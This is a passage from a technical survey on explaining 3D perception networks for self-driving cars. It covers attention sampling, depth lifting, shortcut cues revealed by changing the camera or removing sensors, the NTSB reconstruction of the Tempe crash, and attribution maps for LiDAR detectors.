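where x and y are the point's sideways and vertical distances from the camera's axis, z is its distance ahead, f is the focal length in pixels and (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the picture. *Foundation4D* also corrects for the lens. The query then takes in a weighted average of the features at the projected points:

new evidence = Σ Aₖ · F(pₖ)

Here pₖ is a sampled location in an image, F(pₖ) is the feature at that location, and Aₖ is a weight computed from the query. This operation is called deformable attention.

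An engineer can record every pₖ and Aₖ. *SparseBEV* (2023), a camera detector that worked best with 16 sampling points per frame, includes pictures of its sampling points over three consecutive frames. A similar picture of the person at the kerb would show whether the query sampled the legs, the coat or the post.

The locations a query samples do not show which patch supplied the evidence for "pedestrian". After 16 layers of mixing, a feature sampled on the post may mostly describe the person next to it, and a feature sampled on the coat may contain information about the post. The query may also have received the decisive information from a neighbouring query that sampled somewhere else. The section on tracing camera-based boxes covers whether attention weights can still serve as an explanation. The query ends as 256 numbers, from which the output layers compute the class and the box.

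### From the pictures to one voxel

The occupancy branch uses the same feature pyramid but starts from fixed positions. Its top-down grid covers an area 120 m long and 60 m wide. Each cell has four reference points spread over a height of 8 m, so perhaps only one of the four in the person's cell lies on the body. As in detection, the model projects the points into the images and samples features at learned offsets from them.

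*BEVFormer* (2022), an influential camera model with the same kind of sampling, performed better when each cell could sample around its reference points than when it could sample only the points themselves. The offsets therefore improve accuracy, but they also make a cell's position a less reliable guide to which pixels it uses.

A learned layer then merges the four points into one list of features for the cell, so height is no longer a separate dimension. Further layers enlarge the grid. At the output, the model produces 40 values for filled or free and 400 class scores (40 heights times ten classes) for each column 0.2 m wide, and rearranges them into a stack of 40 voxels. The voxels at the person's head and feet come from the same merged features. An engineer who wants to test what the head voxel depends on cannot delete only the features for that height, because no separate features for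 it exist before the output.

*Foundation4D* builds a new grid for every time step, so other moments can influence a voxel only through the 16 attention layers. BEVFormer instead keeps its previous grid as a memory. It shifts this grid to compensate for the car's movement, then draws on it through attention (*CRISP*, 2026). *BEVFormer v2* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shifts several past grids into the current position and stacks them with the new one. In both versions of BEVFormer, a cell can contain evidence from pictures that the model no longer has. The memory improved BEVFormer's recall most for objects no more than 40% visible. For a person almost hidden by a parked car, the important picture may be one from a second earlier.

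### Explicit depth or learned sampling

Lift-style models move image features into the grid in a way that is easier to inspect. Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, introduced the method. For every position p in the image features, the network computes a feature list c and a set of weights α over about 40 distances between 4 and 45 m. The feature placed at distance d is

c_d = α_d · c

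and each grid cell adds up all the features that land in it. Because the cell is a plain sum, an engineer can calculate exactly what each image position contributed to it. The weights also form a depth map that anyone can look at.

Only this step is transparent. The list c already mixes information from a large part of the picture. In *BEVDet*, a lift-style detector by Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), another network then mixes information from neighbouring grid cells before the output layers compute the boxes.

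A readable depth map may also contribute little to the detections. Li, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *BEVDepth*, noticed that a lift-style detector had a reasonable score even though its depth map was wrong almost everywhere. They replaced the depth weights with other values, which stayed fixed during both training and testing when they were random:

| Depth weights | mAP | Position error |
|---|---|---|
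| Learned | 28.2 | 0.77 m |
| Random, spread over many distances | 24.5 | 0.84 m |
| Random, all on one distance | 17.6 | 0.92 m |
| Measured by LiDAR | 47.0 | 0.39 m |

Random weights spread over many distances lowered the score by only 3.7 points. The researchers attribute this to some of each feature still landing in the right place, where the later layers can locate it. The result shows that a detector can reach most of the original score without any depth estimate, so the depth map on its own is weak evidence about how the detector placed a box. It doesn't prove that the original detector ignored its depth map, because the researchers retrained the network with the random weights.

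The last row shows how much accurate depth can help. *BEVDepth* therefore trains the depth map directly on LiDAR measurements, which reduced its average relative error on objects from 3.03 to 0.23. It also adds layers that mix features across neighbouring distances before they enter the grid, so the features no longer stay exactly where the depth map puts them.

Learned sampling has a different weakness, which follows from the projection formula. Doubling x, y and z leaves u and v unchanged, so a point 18.2 m ahead of the camera and 3.4 m to its right appears at the same place in the image as one 36.4 m ahead and 6.8 m to the right, if the height relative to the camera also doubles. Queries for the two points sample nearly the same features, and the detector may report the same person twice along one line of sight. *DFA3D* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reduced this problem by weighting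 each sample by how well its estimated depth fits the query. This improved mAP by 1.4 points on average across several detectors, and by up to 15.1 points with high-quality depth.

NVIDIA switched from lift-style weights to learned sampling in its occupancy experiments because accuracy improved. *Foundation4D* produces a depth map, but as a separate output alongside the boxes and voxels. Its detection and occupancy branches use the feature pyramid as input, not the depth map, so a correct distance in the map doesn't explain why the model placed a box where it did.

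### LiDAR and fused grids

LiDAR detectors do not have to infer 3D positions from an image, because every laser point comes with a measured position. An engineer can list exactly which points fell into which pillar. The detector then mixes the pillars with convolutions, layers that combine each cell with its neighbours. A layer with a 3 × 3 window passes information one cell further in every direction, so after ten such layers a cell can depend on a block of 21 × 21 cells. With cells of 0.2 m, that block measures 4.2 m on each side, enough to include a post 0.6 m from the person. Layers that work on coarser grids reach further.

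Fusing camera images with laser measurements adds another kind of mixing. *SDGOCC* (Duan, Dang and colleagues, 2025) uses laser measurements to improve the depth step of a lift-style occupancy model. Where a pixel has no laser measurement, the model averages the measurements of nearby pixels that it has assigned to the same class. If two pedestrians overlap in the image, a pixel on one can therefore get a distance partly measured on the other.

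The model then merges its camera grid with a LiDAR grid, using learned weights. A faster version trains the camera grid to resemble the merged one and makes its predictions from the camera grid alone. Features in that camera grid may therefore contain patterns that the network learned from LiDAR.

### Readable positions and unreadable contents

In all these grids, an engineer can identify the cell that covers the place 18.2 m ahead and 3.4 m to the right, because the developers chose the size of the grid and the projection formulas assign each cell to a place. Training reinforces this link by comparing the prediction for each place with the label for that place. If someone swapped the contents of two cells, the boxes or voxels there would end up in the wrong positions.

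No such rule fixes the contents of a cell. Suppose a layer produces a list of 256 numbers f for the cell, and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix W. For any invertible matrix M, replace f with Mf and W with WM⁻¹. The result is the same, because

(WM⁻¹)(Mf) = Wf.

Every number in the list can now stand for a different mix of properties, though the model's output hasn't changed. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each number separately, which limits how the properties can be mixed without changing the output, but nothing in training requires the network to reserve one number for height and another for clothing. Networks can also store more properties than they have numbers, which is called superposition and is covered in the section on probes and sparse autoencoders.

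The training signal is also indirect. Yang and colleagues point out that a detector like BEVFormer computes its loss on predictions made from the grid. The loss reaches the image features only through the sampling step and near the sampled points, so it gives the image encoder little guidance on how to represent 3D information. They added a second detector that works directly on the image features. This improved the results, but the second detector is also trained to predict correct boxes, which doesn't determine what the individual feature values mean.

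The readable position identifies only the place that the cell describes, and the evidence may have come from somewhere else. The cell at the person's position can contain information from the post, from another camera or from a picture taken two seconds earlier.

One common way to examine the features in a grid is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which they vary most. Researchers often show the three strongest directions as red, green and blue. NVIDIA made such a picture of *Foundation4D*'s occupancy features for one scene, and filled and empty areas appear in clearly different colours. This difference does not establish that the network has an internal concept of solid objects and uses it to fill the voxels.

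The picture establishes much less, because the features come from just before the output layers, which separate filled space from free space. Another output layer was trained to predict from the same features which class is on top in each column. Any network that does these tasks well must have features that differ between filled and empty areas, whatever evidence it uses.

PCA can also hide differences that the model uses. Suppose one feature is 10 in filled cells and 0 in free ones, while a second is 0.5 for pedestrians, −0.5 for posts and 0 elsewhere. If half the cells are filled, the first feature has a variance of 25 and the second at most 0.125. The first accounts for more than 99% of the variation, so it would dominate the colours. The output layer could still multiply the second feature by 20 and use it alone to tell pedestrians from posts.

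To find out whether *Foundation4D* uses the direction that separates filled from empty space, someone would have to remove that direction from the features and check whether the filled voxels disappear. Even if they did, the test would not reveal how the network tells pedestrians from posts.

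## Correct detections that rest on the wrong cues

An engineer can test which cues a network uses by changing the scene or the sensors and watching the output, without reading any internal features. Raising the camera by half a metre, for example, leaves the person at the kerb 18.2 m ahead, so the predicted box should not move. Such tests have found cues that give the right answer on the car that recorded the training data and the wrong one elsewhere. A failure doesn't always reveal the cues a network normally uses, because unfamiliar input can also cause errors for unrelated reasons.

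### Distance from the position in the picture

An early experiment came from van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* They studied MonoDepth, a network that estimates the distance of every pixel from a single image. Its training data, KITTI, came from cameras fixed to a car. Two cues could give the distance Z of a vehicle ahead:

Z = f · H / h (apparent size)

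Z = f · Y / y (position)

Here f is again the focal length, H is the vehicle's real height, and h is its height in the image. Y is the camera's height above the road, and y is the distance in the image from the horizon down to where the vehicle touches the road. The two cues agree in ordinary driving images, so accuracy on KITTI can't show which one a network uses.

To separate the two cues, van Dijk and de Croon cut vehicles out of some images and pasted them into others, as if each stood at one to three times its original distance. When they changed both size and position, MonoDepth's estimates followed the intended distance. The estimates became slightly too long and more scattered when only the position changed, and did not change when only the size did. The network therefore estimated distance mainly from where a vehicle met the road. The pasting itself can't explain these results, because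 the network handled pasted vehicles well when both cues agreed.

The position formula works only if the camera's height and angle are known. MonoDepth only partly corrected for tilt. When the horizon shifted in the image, the horizon implied by the depth map shifted only 60% as far in ordinary KITTI images and 71% as far in images cropped to imitate a tilt of two or three degrees. Van Dijk and de Croon also pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road. Both appeared as flat road in the depth map, although a pasted car did not. The network needed a strong edge where the object touched the ground.

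### Cameras in a new place

A network that keeps applying the same formula on a taller vehicle should underestimate distances. Suppose the camera is 1.5 m above the road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The feet of the person at the kerb, 18.2 m away, then appear 82 pixels below the horizon. With the camera 0.76 m higher, they appear 124 pixels below it, and a network still using the formula for a 1.5 m camera height would place the person 12.1 m away.

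In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran this test on single-camera 3D detectors in the driving simulator CARLA, training each detector at one camera height and testing it at others. The table shows their results for the detector GUP Net. Average precision (AP) here counts a box as correct only if it overlaps the labelled one by at least 70% in 3D.

| | Camera 0.70 m lower | Training height | Camera 0.76 m higher |
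|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 9.5 | 53.8 | 7.2 |
| AP with the true depth inserted | 34.8 | 70.0 | 39.0 |
| Average depth error | +0.53 m | +0.03 m | −0.63 m |
| AP of a detector trained at that height | 71.0 | 53.8 | 62.3 |

The bottom row is a control that many such tests lack. Detectors trained at the new camera heights did better at those heights than the original detector did at its own, so the new views are not harder. The depth errors are also in the direction expected if the original detector relies on the position cue. It places boxes too far away when the camera is low and too near when the camera is high.

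But the errors are much smaller than the formula alone would produce. In the example above, the formula would misplace the person by 6 m, while GUP Net's average error was 0.63 m. Other cues must have corrected most of the shift, so position explains only part of the original accuracy. Kumar and colleagues then averaged the network's depth with a second estimate, calculated from the road surface and the known camera height, which errs in the opposite direction. The average depth error almost vanished, but AP rose only to 19.5 and 27.3, so something besides a uniform error in distance also goes wrong at new heights.

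Multi-camera detectors receive the calibration of every camera as an input, but this doesn't protect them much. In *CoIn3D*, Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained BEVDepth, the lift-style detector from the previous section, on nuScenes and tested it on Waymo's public dataset, counting only vehicles within 50 m. It scored 4.0 mAP, against 55.2 for the same design trained on Waymo data. BEVFormer scored 5.4, and PETR, a query-based detector, scored 4.8.

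Waymo's data differ from nuScenes in streets and traffic as well as cameras, so the cause can't be identified from these drops alone. The effect of correcting for camera differences is better evidence. Kuang and colleagues retrained BEVDepth on nuScenes with extra inputs that describe the camera geometry and with views rendered from randomly placed virtual cameras. Its score on Waymo rose to 38.1 mAP, even though its training still included no Waymo images. With the rendered views alone, the score was only 4.1. Adding one correction, dividing the image features by the square of the focal length, raised it to 33.2.

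Most of the loss therefore came from the cameras. The original BEVDepth's weights apparently encoded the focal length of the nuScenes cameras. The experiment doesn't show whether the model estimated distance from an object's size or its position in the image, since the focal length f appears in both formulas.

In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) replayed identical CARLA scenes with 14 camera arrangements, so the streets and traffic stayed the same. The performance of BEVDet, PETR and a camera-only version of the fusion model BEVFusion collapsed almost completely when the field of view changed. One arrangement widened the view of eight cameras from 65° to 90°, which shortens the focal length from about 1,005 to 640 pixels for pictures 1,280 pixels wide. A network that kept using the old value would place the person at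 the kerb 28.6 m away. BEVDet receives the new calibration, but it still has to estimate depth from the picture.

These detectors averaged only 15 to 16 mAP on the cameras they had trained with, so the size of the collapse may not carry over to better detectors. The study suggests that different designs depend on different parts of the camera geometry. Bader and colleagues built a measure of how much two camera arrangements differ and used it to predict which changes would reduce accuracy most. For BEVDet, leaving the field of view out of the measure cut the rank correlation between prediction and result from 0.72 to 0.33. For PETR, leaving out the camera positions cut it from 0.80 to 0.22.

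On the original car, an object's position in the picture is a sound guide to its distance, because the camera is bolted on and stays at nearly the same height. This cue becomes an unreliable shortcut when the same network is used in a van or when a heavy load tilts the car.

### A missing sensor

Fusion models offer a simpler test, which is to take one sensor away. *LiteFusion* lists nuScenes results for detectors that had trained with cameras and LiDAR and then lost the LiDAR:

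| Detector | NDS with both sensors | NDS without LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 71.4 | 7.1 |
| TransFusion | 70.2 | 17.9 |
| MetaBEV | 71.5 | 42.6 |
| FUTR3D | 68.3 | 42.9 |

BEVFusion and MetaBEV use the same kind of image backbone, and their scores differ by 0.1 points when both models have camera and LiDAR input. Without LiDAR, their scores differ by more than 35 points.

The test establishes that BEVFusion can't work without LiDAR features, but not that its boxes rest on LiDAR and the cameras hardly matter. The test replaces the missing LiDAR features with zeros. MetaBEV's designers prepared it for missing sensors, while BEVFusion's later layers had probably never received an empty LiDAR grid. Those layers may have produced nonsense when given zeros alongside camera features, even if the camera features contributed a good deal to the boxes under normal conditions.

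The benchmark *OccStress* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests occupancy networks on damaged camera images or laser scans. EFFOcc, which combines both sensors, scored 49.6 mIoU on clean Waymo data and 48.1 with simulated snow in the camera images. The snow did destroy visual evidence, since it cut the score of the camera-only CVT-Occ from 25.6 to 5.8, so EFFOcc seems to have needed little from its cameras. Yet when some of the cameras failed completely, EFFOcc's score dropped to 32.6. One explanation is that the missing images disturbed the rest of the computation, in which case the 17-point loss greatly overstates how much EFFOcc normally relies on its cameras.

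The opposite error is possible too. A box may survive the loss of a sensor that the model was using, because the other sensor is enough by itself. Cao and colleagues ran a camera-only and a LiDAR-only detector separately on the same 187,544 nuScenes objects:

| | Both found it | Only LiDAR | Only camera | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 37.8% | 22.4% | 8.6% | 31.2% |
| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 37.1% |

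For more than a third of the objects, either sensor alone provided enough evidence for a correct box. A fusion model could use one sensor or both, and removing a sensor might not reveal which. These figures describe the evidence available to two separate networks, so they don't show how any fusion model used it. Researchers can also remove individual laser points instead of a whole sensor, and some of the attribution maps in the next section work this way.

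### Objects and streets out of their usual arrangement

*Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection* (2024) notes that a vehicle is more likely to be on a road than on the grass beside it, and designers have used such context to make detectors more accurate. A correct box around a car may therefore depend partly on the road under it. One could test this directly by moving the car onto a lawn without changing its appearance.

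Evidence of this kind is scarce for 3D detectors in driving. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes a generative method that replaces one object in a recorded scene with another. In the example shown, BEVFusion detected the new object accurately, and the boxes around everything else stayed almost the same. Those other boxes evidently didn't depend much on the exact appearance of the replaced object. But the new object stood where the old one had been, in equally ordinary surroundings. For the person at the kerb, a more useful edit would remove either the metal post or the person and keep the other.

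Zheng and colleagues changed the arrangement of whole streets. They tested five occupancy forecasters, networks that take the current occupancy map and some earlier ones and predict the maps for the next three seconds. In one test they mirrored each sequence left to right, including the labels. This preserves every distance and speed, and a network that had learned only how objects move should do about as well as before. The scores are mIoU on nuScenes:

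| Forecaster | Normal | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|
| OccWorld | 17.2 | 16.3 |
| DOME | 26.8 | 17.5 |
| COME | 34.5 | 19.1 |
| I²-World | 39.8 | 38.1 |
| GenieDrive | 42.6 | 22.7 |

Zheng and colleagues designed a test to imitate a country where people drive on the other side of the road. GenieDrive and COME lost nearly half of their scores on it, while I²-World lost less than two points. GenieDrive and COME must have relied on some difference between left and right, probably the side of the road that people drive on.

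The nuScenes drives come from Boston, where traffic keeps right, and Singapore, where it keeps left, so the data already contain both arrangements, which weakens that explanation. GenieDrive and COME may instead depend on finer details, such as shapes that their encoders had compressed in only one orientation. Separate results for the two cities would help decide between these explanations.

### Weather, night and damaged frames

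Bad weather is the most familiar way to make a detector fail, but it reveals the least about cues. Wu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *UniDA3D*, made night, rain and fog versions of the nuScenes images and kept the original boxes. They describe severe losses for existing camera-only detectors in such conditions. Their fog follows a physical formula:

H = J · t + A · (1 − t)

In fog, the difference in brightness between a coat and the wall directly behind it shrinks to about t · (J₁ − J₂), where J₁ and J₂ are the brightness of the coat and the wall in clear air and t is the fraction of light that reaches the camera without scattering. At t = 0.3, only 30% of the contrast is left, so even a detector that used exactly the right cues would have trouble.

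A drop in performance in fog is evidence of a shortcut only if another detector, trained in fog, does much better on the same pictures. The artificial night images pose a further problem because a generative network produced them. Wu and colleagues warn that such transformations can distort the appearance and geometry of objects, and they did not train on the original boxes for these images.

Comparing two networks on the same damaged pictures avoids part of the problem, since both receive the same remaining information. In *OccStress*, two camera-only occupancy networks have almost equal scores on clean nuScenes images:

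| Images | ViewFormer | STCOcc |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.8 | 41.7 |
| Dark | 19.5 | 30.9 |
| Snow | 6.3 | 21.1 |
| Some cameras failed | 23.3 | 31.2 |
| Dropped frames | 25.3 | 30.3 |

The snowy images still held evidence that STCOcc could use but ViewFormer could not. The comparison doesn't identify which cue made the difference. STCOcc may rely on a certain kind of texture or make heavier use of earlier frames, or it may just have been trained on more varied images.

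Zheng and colleagues also damaged the forecasters' input maps one at a time. Damaging the current map lowered the scores by 17 to 23% on average, depending on the forecaster, while damaging the earliest map that all the forecasters could use lowered them by at most 1.2%. The forecasts therefore relied mostly on the current map, perhaps because older maps largely repeat what it contains.

I²-World has a component that combines features from past moments with the current ones, supposedly to benefit from history. Zheng and colleagues replaced the past features with blurred copies of the current ones and kept the same training objective. The network then reconstructed occupancy maps slightly better, with up to 83.8 mIoU instead of 81.9. The blurred copies contain no history, so at least part of the component's benefit must come from smoothing or added capacity. This test covered only the first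 training stage, in which the network compresses and rebuilds maps, so real history could still improve the forecasts.

High forecasting scores also depend on clean input. GenieDrive scored 42.6 with error-free maps taken from the labels, but 17.8 with maps that STCOcc had predicted from undamaged images.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian:

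| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from LiDAR, as are all later entries) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
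| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

Engineers had written explicit rules for how the software should treat each label, so the investigators could trace the effects of each label exactly. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman who had been walking across the road for several seconds as a new, stationary object. It also treated objects labelled "other" as stationary, because they had no expected destination. When the label stayed at "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, the software predicted that she would continue along the lane she was in. It was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

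The software detected the danger of a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Another rule, which Uber had introduced because of false alarms, then delayed braking for one second. The car began to slow down 0.2 seconds before it hit her. The board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

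The log contains the labels but no reasons for them. The classifier may have switched labels because the bicycle changed the outline of the person beside it, because few training examples showed people pushing bicycles, or because the pattern of laser points changed as the car approached. Any of these would produce the same log entries. Distinguishing between them would require rerunning the classifier on altered recordings, for example with the laser points on the bicycle removed. Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its label changes, which works regardless of why the label changed.

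## Tracing LiDAR detections back to points

Rerunning the Tempe classifier without the laser points on the bicycle would test one suspected cue for one object. An attribution map covers the whole scan, giving every laser point a score meant to show how much it mattered to a particular box. For the person at the kerb, high scores on the head and shoulders would suggest that the detector relied on the upper body, while high scores on the metal post would suggest that it used a shortcut. Researchers have made such maps for LiDAR detectors since 2021, mostly by adapting methods designed for images.

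### Why image methods need changes

An image has a value at every pixel, so a researcher can hide part of it by painting those pixels grey. A LiDAR scan has points only where the laser hit something, and there is no neutral value like grey for a point. The researcher has to delete or move a point to hide it.

The number of points on a surface also falls with the square of the distance, because the gap between neighbouring laser beams grows in proportion to the distance. If the person at the kerb returns 60 points at 18.2 m, the same person returns about 15 at twice that distance. Deleting 50 points would leave ten in the first case and none in the second. In *OccAM's Laser*, Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on KITTI, where a car 10 m away fills about four times as many 20 cm voxels as one 50 m away.

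Detectors also differ from image classifiers in their output. A classifier produces a score for each class, and an explanation only has to account for that score. A detector's box can move by half a metre while its pedestrian score stays the same, so an explanation of the box must cover its position, size and heading as well as the score. It must also be specific to one box, because a street may contain several pedestrians.

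Many methods for explaining image models use gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. Some LiDAR detectors sort the points into a grid, and this step has no gradient, so gradients can be computed for the grid cells but not for the individual points.

### Where the network is active

An early method avoided gradients altogether. In 2021, Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Sparse Activation Maps for Interpreting 3D Object Detection*, combined a layer's features with the weights that the next layer applies to them. For class c and the grid cell at (x, y), the map is

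Map(x, y) = (1/M) · Σₘ Aₘ(x, y) · w̄ₘ

Here Aₘ is the m-th of M features in that cell, and w̄ₘ is the average of the weights that connect this feature to class c. An ordinary convolution would spread isolated points into the empty cells around them, and averaging the weights first prevents this.

Chen and colleagues applied this to three detectors on KITTI: SECOND, which uses voxels, and Part-A² and PV-RCNN, which also process individual points. In the scenes they show, the maps peaked at the centres of the labelled cars, with weaker activity along the road that they link to false detections. SECOND had the most of this weaker activity and PV-RCNN the least, in line with their average precision for cars (78.6 and 83.6). They compared the maps by eye and in only a few scenes.

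These maps add little to the boxes. The last layer's map is nearly a picture of the class scores, so it shows where the detector places cars but not which points caused those detections. Averaging can also hide evidence. Suppose a layer with a 3 × 3 window gives a feature the weight +1 on the left, −1 on the right and 0 elsewhere. The layer responds strongly when the feature appears on one side only, but the weights average to zero, so the feature disappears from the map.

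### Removing points at random

OccAM's Laser treats the detector as a black box and changes only its input. It adapts *RISE* (2018), a method for image classifiers, and the extension of RISE to 2D detectors in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020). To explain one box, it takes these steps:

1. Divide the space into cubes with sides of 20 cm. For each cube, keep all its points or delete all of them, at random.
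2. Run the detector on the remaining points and measure how well any of the new boxes matches the original one.
3. Repeat this 3,000 times, turning and shifting the grid of cubes at random each time.
4. Give each point the average match over all the runs in which it was present.

As a formula, the score of point j is

ψⱼ = E[S | point j kept]

where S is the similarity between the original box and the best match among the new ones. S is zero unless the new box has the same class and overlaps the original. Otherwise it is a product of four factors:

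S = confidence × (1 − distance between centres) × overlap after alignment × (1 − difference in heading)

The distance is in metres and the heading in radians, and neither bracket can fall below zero. Suppose that after a deletion the detector still finds the person at the kerb with a confidence of 0.70, but the centre has moved by 0.2 m, the aligned boxes overlap by 0.9 and the heading is off by 0.1 radians. Then S = 0.70 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.45.

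Because points thin out with distance, the method keeps a larger share of cubes farther away, with 15% kept at 25 m. Schinagl and colleagues showed that this holds the average similarity almost constant over distance. With a fixed rate, the detector would nearly always find near objects and miss far ones, which would not show which points matter. One KITTI scan took about 50 seconds with PointPillars on a single graphics card.

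For cars, PointPillars depended heavily on the licence plates, which reflect laser light strongly, and on roof rails and window pillars. SECOND depended less on the plates and more on the front window pillars, thin structures that the coarse columns of PointPillars may blur. For pedestrians, the head and shoulders were the most important area in every detector tested. The important areas also varied with the part of the output being explained. A car's predicted heading depended mainly on the roof, and its predicted size more on the front window pillars.

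The maps made some false detections easier to understand. When PointPillars misclassified a rubbish container as a car, the map highlighted the container's upper rear edge, which Schinagl and colleagues think the network mistook for a roof rail. A trailer misclassified as a car had high scores on its licence plate. These explanations are plausible guesses, because the maps show only where the high scores are.

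A second PointPillars network, trained without reflectivity values, gives better evidence that the maps depend at least partly on what a network has learned. Licence plates should matter less to this network, and its map did shift towards the edges of the car.

Strangely, some detected boxes contained no laser points. For these, the maps highlighted the ground around the box, where the points had a distinctively shaped gap. When Schinagl and colleagues deleted every point inside the detected boxes, the detector's confidence and the overlap with the original boxes stayed above zero. PointPillars evidently uses an object's surroundings, and a gap in the scan can count as evidence for an object.

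### Gradients, and a way to flag false boxes

Gradient methods need far fewer runs of the detector, but they require access to its internals. A plain gradient shows only the effect of a tiny change. If a detector is already very confident, its score may barely react to small changes in the very points that made it confident. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) to deal with this. The method starts from an uninformative input, the baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up the gradients along the way:

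IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

F is the output to explain, and t runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the real input x. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. For images, the baseline is often a black picture.

Gu, Abdelzad and Czarnecki (2022), in *XC*, used this method and plain gradients on PointPillars. They doubted that scaling a point cloud towards zero would be meaningful, so they started from the top-down grid that PointPillars builds from its columns. The attributions therefore belong to columns 16 cm wide rather than to single points.

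They wanted to know whether attributions could separate correct boxes from false ones without anyone looking at the maps. Their explanation concentration (XC) is the share of the attribution that falls inside the predicted box:

XC = attribution inside the box / attribution in the whole scan

The score includes a 0.2 m margin around the box and excludes attributions below 0.1. Another version counts cells instead of adding up their values. If 40 cells have a large enough attribution and 10 of them lie in the box, the score is 0.25. Gu and colleagues computed separate scores for positive attributions, which raise the class score, and negative ones, which lower it.

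The idea was tested on about 67,000 boxes from each of three PointPillars networks trained on KITTI. The table compares several ways of ranking the boxes. The first measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct box ranks above a randomly chosen false one. The second is the area under the precision-recall curve for boxes labelled "pedestrian", of which only 7% were correct.

| Ranking by | AUROC, all classes | Precision-recall area, pedestrians |
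|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Number of laser points in the box | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Best XC from Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| Best XC from plain gradients | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| The detector's own class score | 0.97 | 0.76 |

Concentration clearly helps predict whether a box is correct, but the class score is better on both measures and requires no extra computation. Combining them helped a little for pedestrian boxes with fewer than 100 points, where a small network that used the class score and all four XC scores raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.49 to 0.54.

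A score can be a useful warning signal without being a faithful explanation. The best XC score in the table counts the negative attributions, so it measures where the evidence against the object lies. The fixed threshold may also make XC depend on the class score. Under completeness, a box with a low class score has less total attribution, so fewer of its cells reach 0.1.

Plain gradients worked better than Integrated Gradients for pedestrians, apparently because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). In an empty column both values are zero, so the column gets no attribution, even if the network uses it. This is partly why Integrated Gradients produces tidier pictures, but Gu and colleagues point out that empty space can help to identify an object. Cars are mostly hollow, with points on the outside, while pedestrians are filled with points. Leaving the factor out raised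 the average precision-recall area for pedestrians from 0.15 to 0.32, still below the 0.55 for plain gradients.

### Factorised features and the usual tests

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FFAM*, combined gradients with the network's internal features. Their method looks for patterns that recur in the features of the filled voxels, then narrows the result down to one box:

1. Factorise the features. The method approximates the feature list Fᵢ of each voxel as a sum of 64 shared patterns Wⱼ with weights Hᵢⱼ, none of them negative: Fᵢ ≈ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ Wⱼ. Liu and colleagues call the patterns concepts and expect them to match parts such as wheels or roofs.
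2. Add up the weights for each voxel, Vᵢ = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ. A voxel in which many concepts are active gets a high value.
3. Compute how strongly the chosen box reacts to each voxel. For this, the method adds up the absolute values of the box's numbers and takes the gradient of the total with respect to the voxel's features. The sum of the gradient's absolute values is ωᵢ.
4. Rescale both values and multiply them, so a voxel scores highly only if it is rich in concepts and matters to this box.
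5. Give each laser point a weighted average of up to 16 voxels nearby. Ordinary interpolation between neighbours would fail here because most of them are empty.

Step 3 can also use a single number, such as the height of the box, to explain that number alone. When it uses all the numbers, a one-metre difference in position counts as much as a difference of one full unit in confidence.

Liu and colleagues evaluated the maps with three common tests, including deletion and insertion, which come from *RISE*. Deletion is the test from Florez-Zela's audit, applied to laser points instead of pixels. Here the curve tracks how much the predicted box overlaps the labelled one, and a small area under it indicates a good map. If the box vanishes after the first few points are removed, the area is close to 0. Insertion starts without the points and adds the highest-scoring ones first, so a large area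 indicates a good map.

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, which measures how often the point with the highest score lies inside the labelled box.

The table shows the results for SECOND on KITTI and for CenterPoint on Waymo's dataset. Grad-CAM and ODAM are gradient methods made for images. Grad-CAM produces one map per class, while ODAM produces one per object.

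| Method | Deletion, KITTI | Insertion, KITTI | Pointing, KITTI | Deletion, Waymo | Insertion, Waymo | Pointing, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.335 | 0.797 | 0.093 | 0.332 | 0.805 | 0.028 |
| ODAM | 0.134 | 0.885 | 0.901 | 0.252 | 0.853 | 0.917 |
| OccAM | 0.286 | 0.863 | 0.946 | 0.562 | 0.871 | 0.691 |
| FFAM | 0.071 | 0.907 | 0.991 | 0.095 | 0.897 | 0.975 |

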